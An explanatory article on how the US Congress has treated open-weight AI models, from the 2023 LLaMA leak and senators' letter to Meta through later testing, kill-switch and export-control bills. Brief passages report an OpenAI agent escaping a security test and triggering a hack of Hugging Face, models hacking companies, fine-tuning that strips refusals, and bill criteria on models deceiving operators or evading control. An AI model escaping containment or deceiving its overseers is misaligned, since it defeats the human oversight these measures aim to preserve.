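# The US Congress and open-weight AI models since the Hawley-Blumenthal letter of 2023

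## The LLaMA leak, the senators' letter and the hearings of 2023

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer publishes as a file anyone can download. Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have argued over whether the law should limit such releases. They have proposed conditions that a developer must meet before publishing a model, export controls on American models, and restrictions on the use of Chinese models in the United States. Much of the argument goes back to LLaMA, a language model that Meta, the owner of Facebook, released to selected researchers in February 2023. The model leaked within days. That June, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and asked him to account for the leak.

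### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model produces text by predicting one word at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. The surrounding code is short by comparison and often public, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

Training a model's weights is expensive, but copying them costs little. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers describe the model, puts the training time for the largest version, with 65 billion weights, at about 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics chips. At two bytes per weight, that version takes up roughly 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The version with 13 billion weights runs on a single graphics chip.

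Most of LLaMA's leading competitors in early 2023 were closed models. Their developers kept the weights on their own servers and let others use the models through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer of a closed model can monitor what users send and receive, refuse a request, ban a customer, or change the model for everyone overnight. Somebody who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see what they do with it, and can also train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, takes little effort. Touvron and colleagues report that a brief round raised the largest LLaMA's score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 63.4 to 68.9 percent. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing requests.

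Recall fails because everyone who has downloaded the weights keeps a complete, working model, even if a website deletes its copy. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system through which LLaMA spread, does not need a central website, because people who have the file send pieces of it to those who want it. A developer can publish a safer version later, but the old one will still work.

In 2023 senators and witnesses mostly said "open source" when they meant published weights. The phrase comes from software, where it refers to source code that anyone may read, change and reuse.

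### The release and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company said it would share the weights case by case with academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories, under a noncommercial licence meant to "prevent misuse". It justified sharing them by arguing that few researchers could afford to train a model of this quality, so few could study why such models produce biased, toxic or false text.

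Meta's limits on access to LLaMA lasted only days. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a member of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had posted a torrent of the model, and called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process and that the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". The company also appeared to be sending takedown requests. The code-sharing site GitHub received one that alleged copyright infringement, and the copy it identified went offline. Meta still said it would continue its open research, Fortune (2023) reported.

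### The letter of 6 June 2023

Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Three weeks before they wrote to Zuckerberg, they held a hearing with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The press release *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) refers to that hearing.

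The senators acknowledged several benefits of openness before arguing against it. In their five-page U.S. Senate letter (2023), they agreed that open access lets a larger community find and fix flaws, and that a full copy of a model permits research and testing that closed systems do not readily allow. They also wrote that if a few companies hold all the expertise, innovation may suffer and the incumbents may become more entrenched.

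The senators objected to LLaMA's release mainly because Meta could not control the model afterwards. They argued that the developer of a closed model can respond to abuse as it appears, whereas an open model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They also wrote that Meta had done little to make LLaMA refuse harmful requests. LLaMA would write a note in which the sender pretends to be somebody's son in need of money, which ChatGPT would decline to do, and it would also answer requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators held Meta responsible for the leak as well as the release, because the company "should have known" that a model with so few protections in place would spread.

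The senators' point about control is sound, and it does not depend on Meta having done anything wrong. Their comparison of LLaMA's refusals with ChatGPT's is weaker than it looks. ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a base model. Meta had said in its documentation that it had not trained LLaMA with human feedback and that the model could produce offensive text. Completing a scam letter is normal behavior for a base model. It is fair to ask whether a company should release one, but adding refusals would have helped less than the senators implied, because anyone with the weights can remove them.

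Only two of the letter's examples of harm concern LLaMA directly. People had used it to run conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. The news headline in the senators' footnote also gives rising costs as a reason for the takedown. The most serious abuse in the letter involved other systems. People had made pornographic deepfakes of real people with Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and obscene text about children. The senators wrote that such deepfakes feature women 96 percent of the time, but the title of one of the two articles in that footnote gives 96 percent as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. The senators offered only a prediction of fraud and cybercrime with LLaMA itself, which they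 called "easy to imagine".

The senators also wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier publicly available models in size and sophistication. They were wrong about size, since BLOOM, an earlier open model with about 175 billion weights, was larger. Meta's own researchers support the claim about sophistication. Touvron and colleagues name BLOOM and three other open models and say that none was competitive with the better closed ones.

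The letter ended with nine questions, due on 15 June. It was a request for information and not a subpoena.

- **Before the release.** Had Meta assessed the risk that LLaMA would reach people it had not approved? How many researchers had it approved, by what criteria, with what safeguards against onward sharing, and after consulting whom? What had it done in training to keep the model from helping with fraud, self-harm and cybercrime?
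- **After the leak.** What had Meta done to limit the damage and to track where the model went, including any use in spam campaigns against its own users? Had it changed its policies on sharing models?
- **Future releases.** Had it considered giving researchers access through an API, or in a closed environment on its own machines? Did it have a rule for when a model is too capable, or too large, to publish? Would it publish its risk evaluations, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4?
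- **Personal data.** Had Meta trained LLaMA on anything from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and when does it use their data for AI research?

### Had Meta considered the ethics of release?

The letter's sharpest criticism is that in the paper and the model card (a short technical description that developers publish with a model), Meta "appears not to have even considered" the ethical implications of LLaMA's public release. Readers can check this criticism against both documents, which are public.

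Touvron and colleagues devote a section of the paper to bias, toxicity and misinformation. They ran the model on about 100,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and found that the largest version was the most toxic. On prompts that asked for a polite and respectful reply, its average toxicity score was 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.081 for the smallest. They also tested for stereotypes in nine categories and found the model slightly less biased on average than two older models, but particularly biased on religion. A test with pronouns and occupations showed gender bias. On questions designed to catch common falsehoods, the largest version answered truthfully 57 percent of the time, about twice the rate of OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3. The researchers add that these tests "are not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

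Meta's *LLaMA Model Card* has a section headed "Ethical considerations", in which the company lists misinformation and harmful, biased or offensive content among the risks. Meta tells developers not to build products on LLaMA without further work on those risks, and says it filtered the training data by similarity to Wikipedia and the pages Wikipedia cites. A copy of the card is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, alongside a converted version of the weights.

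Meta did not ignore ethics, but the senators wrote about the ethics of the release, and on that they have a much better case. The tests in the paper all measure what the model tends to write when prompted, not what a person could deliberately use it to do, such as run a fraud or write malware. Neither document mentions the possibility that the weights would spread beyond approved users. The discussion of release covers only its benefits: faster research, more robust models, and less carbon because others need not repeat the training. Only the February announcement touches on the risks, and there Meta relied on the licence and the vetting, which both stopped working when the weights leaked.

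### Critics of the letter, and Llama 2

Supporters of open models took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that it carried an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure the platforms that host open models next, regulating open source without passing a law. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber of the University of California, Berkeley, compared the episode to Microsoft's campaign against the free operating system Linux in the 1990s. Neither Falcon nor Weber offered evidence of coordination. The commercial interest they describe is real, since closed developers lose customers when a free substitute appears, but that does not make the senators' argument about control less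 true.

Vipul Ved Prakash disputed the substance of the letter. His company, Together, led RedPajama, a project to make an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, and he had earlier helped build a widely used spam filter. He said spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they have much cheaper ways to write spam. He added that criminals write malicious programs in ordinary programming languages, which nobody proposes to restrict. This is a good reply to the harms the letter listed in 2023, but a weaker one to the worry that later models will help criminals do things they cannot already do cheaply.

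The most careful objection came from Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, and he wanted rules for large models. But he thought this release was an acceptable risk because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and he thought it often better to regulate what people do with a technology than who can have it. Size is a poor guide to capability here, since Touvron and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large, on most tests. Manning's point about capability holds up better. Even the fine-tuned LLaMA scored 68.9 percent on the multiple-choice exam, against 77.4 percent for the OpenAI model that the paper cited in February as the state of the art. Manning also noted that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates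 had since released a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have changed little. That may be the hardest point for Congress to answer, because a rule that binds Meta would not bind an institute in Abu Dhabi.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, licensing the weights to businesses as well as researchers and attaching an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* advised developers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and on reducing risks in a model's inputs and outputs. The guide partly addressed the complaint about thin documentation. However, Meta still had no way to recall released weights, and the guide could help only with developers who wanted to follow it.

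### What witnesses told Congress

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, gave the first notable defence of open models before Congress that summer. In March he had cautioned users against uploading the leaked LLaMA weights. In June he told the House Science Committee that open science and open-source AI were "extremely aligned" with American values and interests and had driven the field's progress so far, VentureBeat reported.

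Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee heard the opposite case on 25 July from three witnesses: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to a closed model; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. None of them spoke for releasing large models. Most of the exchange on open source came near the end, when Blumenthal brought up the letter (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He said Llama 2 had come with more documentation of its safety work, but that business interests seemed to be driving Meta's decisions.

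Bengio went furthest, saying that the immediate remedy was to stop releasing large trained models. Earlier in the hearing, he had warned that someone could tune a published model to act as an internet troll for a tiny fraction of the model's original cost. He said government could stop the releases because so few companies were able to make such models. He described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, then repeated a question from his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: if nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs? He did not argue that the models of 2023 were comparable to bombs. He proposed that government define what counts as a dangerous system, keep the definition up to date, and require careful evaluation before release.

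Amodei's position was narrower. He said that small and medium open models were fine and that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", but he worried about where they were heading. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons, and had found that current systems could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that systems would be able to supply all of them in two to three years. A company that publishes such a model gives up the ability to monitor its use, change it or cut people off, which it would keep by running the model itself. Amodei said there might be ways to build safeguards into open weights that are harder to remove, and he wanted Congress to challenge the advocates of open release to find them.

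Russell raised liability. He said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, a warning on the packet would not excuse the company. He also wanted a way to trace harmful output back to the model that produced it. His main proposal that day was for government to force systems that break certain rules off the market until their makers could show that it would not happen again. This fits open weights badly. A developer can take a closed model offline the same afternoon, but once weights are published, such an order would stop only further official downloads and leave every existing copy running. Russell's idea of redesigning computers to run only programs they can verify as safe comes closer to addressing the problem, but he was describing a different kind of digital ecosystem, not a bill.

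Hawley did not take part in this exchange. He had said earlier that it would be a nightmare for one, two or three corporations to control AI. That concern is one of the best arguments for publishing weights, but nobody at the hearing made the connection. Blumenthal already favoured licences for companies that develop high-risk AI, and he and Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework later that year.

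In September 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended a forum on AI held by Senate leaders, where he agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards (Zuckerberg, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*). Six days later, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued for open models before the Senate Intelligence Committee (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*). He said that openness improves safety because many outsiders can test a model, find its weaknesses and fix them publicly. He said it also widens access, because most businesses and universities could never build such a model themselves, and he cited the internet, which runs largely on open-source software, as a precedent. He also argued that openness serves the national interest because the United States would improve open models faster than its adversaries could adopt them.

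Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was not persuaded. In the hearing transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he says that talk of democratizing access reminds him of the early social media companies, which promised to work out the guardrails later and, in his view, never did. He asked LeCun how he would put guardrails on open models. LeCun defended openness but did not name a guardrail. He said that the systems released so far were basic infrastructure, of little use until somebody adapts them, and that open platforms had won on the internet because they were safer and easier to customize.

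Warner also worried that published weights help foreign governments as much as they help startups and hobbyists, a concern that later became the basis for proposals on export controls. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, told the committee that how widely a country uses a technology matters more than who invents it, and that China lags badly in this. By his count, China had 29 universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, while the United States had 159. LeCun took up the argument, which does support his position, because everybody can download a published model on the same day and any American advantage has to come from using it better. But Ding did not go as far as LeCun. He thought openness made sense for basic architecture, like the protocols of the internet. For specific, powerful models he preferred an API,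 which lets researchers experiment while the developer sets the rules. Developers in China, for example, could not use ChatGPT.

LeCun and Amodei held similar views on the models that already existed. Amodei thought the risks of those releases were limited, and LeCun told the committee that not every model "can or should be" open. They disagreed about later models, but neither told Congress at what level of capability a developer should stop publishing. Hawley and Blumenthal had asked Meta that in June, in the sixth of their nine questions.

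## Bills that set conditions before a model's weights are released

In September 2023, three months after their letter to Meta, Blumenthal and Hawley published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, an outline for a federal AI law. Its central proposal was to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. These companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body, which could audit applicants. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents.

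A licence suits open weights better than many other rules because a company must meet its conditions before releasing anything. Revoking the licence later might stop the company's next model, but every copy of the model already released would still work. The framework was only an outline. The senators did not define "sophisticated" or propose a separate rule for open release, so Meta could not have told from the framework whether LLaMA needed a licence.

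### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Two years later, on 29 September 2025, Hawley introduced a narrower and more precise proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 2938, with Blumenthal as co-sponsor. It applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce counts as its developer, whatever their size or revenue. Deploying a system means releasing it, selling it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, and the definition expressly includes open-source release. Uploading weights to Hugging Face would therefore count as deployment, as would opening a chatbot to the public.

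The developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever the Secretary of Energy requests for it, which could include code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. Its testers would try to bypass the models' restrictions, using methods at least as good as those they expect from real attackers. They would gather data on how likely each model is to escape control, deceive its operators or become a weapon for a foreign adversary. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks.

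The bill sets no passing score and does not let the Secretary reject a model that tests badly, so it does not explicitly require the government approval that some press coverage described. A developer that took part, answered every request and received an alarming report could publish the weights the next day. The "approval" reading has some basis, though, because the bill does not define participation. The department could perhaps insist on finishing its tests before a release, or delay a developer with repeated requests. The lack of a passing score matters most for open weights, because a developer has to act on a bad report before publishing them, whereas the developer of a closed model can still act after launch.

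The senators seem to have wanted to gather evidence before setting permanent rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The bill therefore leaves the 2023 licensing proposal for the Energy Department to study. The department would also work out options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligent AI seemed likely to arise. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

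### People who adapt open weights

The words "substantially modifies" could cover thousands of people in the case of an open-weight model. They matter little for a closed model, because outsiders can change it only as far as its developer allows.

Suppose a company publishes a model above the threshold, and a university group fine-tunes it to answer medical questions and posts the result. The new version is probably a covered system, because its total training still exceeds 10^26 operations. If the change is substantial, the group also counts as a developer. It must then take part in federal testing even if the original company already did, and it owes at least $1 million a day if it posts the model before doing so. A hospital chain that adapts the model without publishing it may also have to participate, because that duty does not depend on deployment. Someone who only reposts the original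 file appears to have no such duty, because they neither made nor changed the model.

Whether the medical group counts as a developer depends on the word "substantially", which the senators left undefined. Nearly all fine-tuning takes trivial computing compared with the original training, but its effect may not be trivial. Removing a model's refusals, for example, takes very little computing, yet it undoes the safeguards that the senators had pressed Meta about in 2023. If so little retraining is enough to count, the medical group is probably a developer too, and it is far more likely to comply than a criminal who wants a model for fraud. An exemption for small and noncommercial developers would fix most of this problem without weakening the bill much.

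### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its safety duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

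On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9925, which covers only the most advanced models. Two days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a security test and triggered a hack of Hugging Face (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

The threshold is the same as in the Senate bill. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is an entity that has trained such a model or started to. Because this definition covers training but not modification, the university group would most likely have no duties. But a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model, and somebody could argue that the group "trained" it.

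Duties grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for a yearly outside audit and register with the department. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

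These tiers could benefit a company that gives its models away. A company counts as large only if it exceeds both thresholds, so a laboratory that publishes weights and earns under $50 million stays in the bottom tier however much it spends. (Meta would not, because all of its revenue counts.) Laboratories in the bottom tier do not have to write a risk plan. The release report has to cover risk assessments made under such a plan, so a laboratory without one might have no assessments to report.

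The bill defines deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes publishing weights almost exactly. It also covers a company that first sells access to a closed model and later publishes the weights. The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a significant change in how a company deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary, and the company would have to publish a new report. This is sensible because an assessment that assumes the developer can monitor and ban users no longer holds once the weights are public.

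The developer must publish the report before or when it releases the model. The report covers the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, and the risk assessments and their results, though the developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. Publishing both at once is tolerable for a closed model, because the company can still withdraw it if outsiders object, but an objection to open weights would come too late. Requiring even a few weeks between the report and the release would make the report much more useful. The House bill's maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million a day for each violation, which is roughly the Senate bill's minimum.

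The bill also requires a developer to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it has good reason to believe that somebody has stolen a frontier model's weights or gained unauthorized access to them. The 2023 LLaMA leak shows what this would change, setting aside whether LLaMA was large enough to be covered. The bill does not count giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation as deployment, so Meta might have shared LLaMA with some researchers without a public report. Once the weights appeared in a torrent on 4chan, Meta would have had to report the leak within 72 hours, but the government would have been no better able to get the file back.

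### What the threshold leaves out

LLaMA's size is not a detail, because it would have put the model outside both bills. A standard estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Two of the six go into making a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four into working out how to adjust the weight afterwards. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

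6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

The threshold is about 180 times higher. Llama 3.1, which Meta published in 2024, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold.

A computing threshold is partly meant to leave most models out. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act concentrates on "the largest developers and most advanced models", Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A threshold spares startups and universities, and it is easy to apply because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training begins.

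But the amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do, and it gets rougher as methods improve. By the same formula, LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version, which trained on about a trillion tokens, took only a quarter as much computing as GPT-3 and did better on most tests. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, weakens the link further. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, so if a model trained with 10^25 operations had a dangerous ability, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The Senate bill is a little more flexible because it lets the Secretary of Energy propose a broader or narrower definition, but the change takes effect only after Congress approves it in a joint resolution.

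### Halting a model that people have already downloaded

Unlike S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. Anyone who defies an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

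Such an order would work as well on open weights as on a closed model if it came before publication. At least at the biggest companies, the Secretary could learn of the danger in time, because the outside body that assesses those companies must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

The order would achieve much less after publication. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. The developer would have to stop offering the weights for download, and a site such as Hugging Face might have to stop distributing them on the developer's behalf. The order would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, because that person is acting alone.

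Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any model that anyone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This would keep a developer from relaunching a suspended model under another name. The order still binds only the same people, so it would not apply to a fine-tuned copy on a hobbyist's computer.

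The government has more control over closed models than over open-weight ones, and it has already used it. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). In the letter's view, sudden suspensions through a "black-box" process may drive customers to Chinese models. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this concern by replacing other federal powers to suspend models over imminent catastrophic risk with a single procedure that has written findings, deadlines and court review.

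In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a separate House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model and cut off its users, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. Ignoring an order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to companies that operate a model developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offer it through an interface or hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

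A company that only publishes weights does not fit that description. Lieu agrees that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he calls "a difficult problem" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). This slightly understates the bill's reach, because a cloud company that earned enough from running an open-weight model for customers would qualify. The government could then shut down that service, but this would not affect the published weights.

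Homeland Security would also have to update the bill's definitions every year and consider how developers make their weights available. It could try to use those updates to extend the bill to publishers of weights. But no publisher can shut off copies that run on other people's machines, so applying the same duty to them would effectively ban the release.

### Supporters, critics and progress in Congress

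Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard instead of differing state rules, and much of the opposition is to overriding those state rules. The bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for reporting, audits or incidents connected with catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter" when the June draft came out, according to the Washington Examiner.

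*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nothing in the bill ties the limits on states to the federal duties. If a court struck down the reporting rules, the states would still have no power to replace them. This is a reasonable worry, because courts usually leave the rest of a law standing when they strike down one part. A developer of open-weight models could then face no reporting duty from either level of government. Adding one sentence to the bill that makes the limits on states depend on the federal duties would prevent this.

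Other critics want stronger rules, including a safety group that told Roll Call the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted the bill to include language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Mark Warner proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release, according to Reuters.

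The events behind this pressure did not involve published weights. Lieu's case for acting in 2026 was that advanced closed models were already hacking other companies. That supports rules on testing and containment, but it is little evidence on whether open release is too dangerous. The argument for conditions on open weights is still mostly the one from 2023, that a mistaken release cannot be undone. It is a better argument for testing before release than for how either bill treats the results. Under S. 2938 a bad result has no legal effect, and under the FRONTIER Act the government can step in only if the risk is both catastrophic and imminent.

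Neither bill had advanced far by the autumn of 2026. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. In August 2026 the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images posted without consent. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

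Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another AI safety bill that month, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). There was no sign by early December that either chamber had passed S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act or the AI Kill Switch Act. All three lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

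## Export controls on American model weights

In 2023 Senator Mark Warner worried that published weights help foreign governments as much as American startups. The United States usually addresses that problem with export controls, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, applies the act to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS licences depend on who will receive an item, and a developer that publishes weights can't control who receives them.

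### How an export control works

BIS keeps a list of sensitive items. An exporter checks the item, destination, recipient and intended use, and applies for a licence if the combination requires one. Sending a file abroad counts as an export. Exporters can usually send unlisted items without a licence. The main exceptions are for embargoed countries, certain uses such as weapons programmes, and recipients on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organizations that American suppliers need a licence to serve.

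Published software is normally exempt from export controls. In a letter to Congress, the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, quotes the exemption as covering software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on an open website can meet that test.

Suppose an American laboratory sells the weights of a closed model to a company in Shanghai. The sale has a named buyer, so BIS could review it and say no, provided that a rule covered the weights. In 2024 no rule did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) complains that a top American company could sell its most powerful system to China without even applying for a licence. (A buyer on the Entity List would have been an exception.)

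If the laboratory posts the same file publicly on Hugging Face, the company in Shanghai can download it for free, and the exemption may prevent BIS from regulating the posting. Removing the exemption would still not let BIS approve the download in Lyon and refuse the one in Shanghai, because anyone in Lyon could pass the file on. A licence requirement for public posting is in practice a ban on posting unless BIS is willing to let the whole world have the model.

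### The ENFORCE Act

Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act, H.R. 8315, on 8 May 2024 with one other Republican and two Democrats. The bill, which AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) reproduces in full, would amend the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It defines an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, "including artificial intelligence model weights".

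The new powers would apply only to "covered" systems. The Commerce Department would have to define the term within a year. Until it did, a system would be covered if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The bill gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A system would also be covered if somebody could foreseeably modify it to do such things, or if it resembled models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly. Systems that met any of these criteria would be covered even if they had safeguards.

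That test, which depends on what a model can do, suits open weights better than the computing threshold in the later testing bills, because it would cover a small model with a dangerous ability however little computing went into it. But a developer might not know whether a model is covered until after training and testing it.

The bill would allow, but not require, the President to make Americans get a licence before exporting covered systems. The same discretionary power would extend to other activities that may support a system's development or use, and to certain other technologies essential to national security. The committee gives the example that BIS could make American laboratories carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

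#### Would it have affected open models?

McCaul told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bill would let BIS control closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to remarks the committee published. Reuters had reported that the bill would remove obstacles to regulating exports of open-source AI. As introduced, the bill would give BIS the power to regulate those exports, so McCaul's assurance depended on BIS choosing not to use it.

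The bill has no exemption for open models. Its definition covers weights whether or not anyone has published them, and it lets the President require licences even for "items that are not subject to control" under the existing law, of which published weights are an obvious example. BIS's rules would have kept their exemption for published software, so nobody would have needed a licence on the day the bill became law. But BIS can narrow that exemption by regulation, as it did in 2020 for files that let a machine make gun parts, which remain controlled even when posted online.

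The roadblock Reuters referred to is in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President block foreign transactions in a declared emergency. The act protects trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and a developer could argue that these include weights. The protection does not cover materials controlled under an older export law that Congress has since repealed. ENFORCE would replace the reference to that law with one to ECRA. The committee's summary accurately describes this as an update, but the change would also prevent a developer from using the informational-materials argument against an emergency order once BIS controlled the weights under ECRA.

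The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release on the bill's introduction, *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*, also promised that BIS would gain no authority over existing systems, but the introduced text has no cut-off date. The bill would have immediately covered any existing model that met the risk test, though the sponsors may have believed that none did.

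The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, 2024). LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists that vote as the last action on the bill. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's interests had shifted by 22 April 2026, when it approved 22 measures in one sitting, most of them on export controls. None of the descriptions in its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) matches the ENFORCE Act. One of the measures, H.R. 6996, would help American companies export AI systems.

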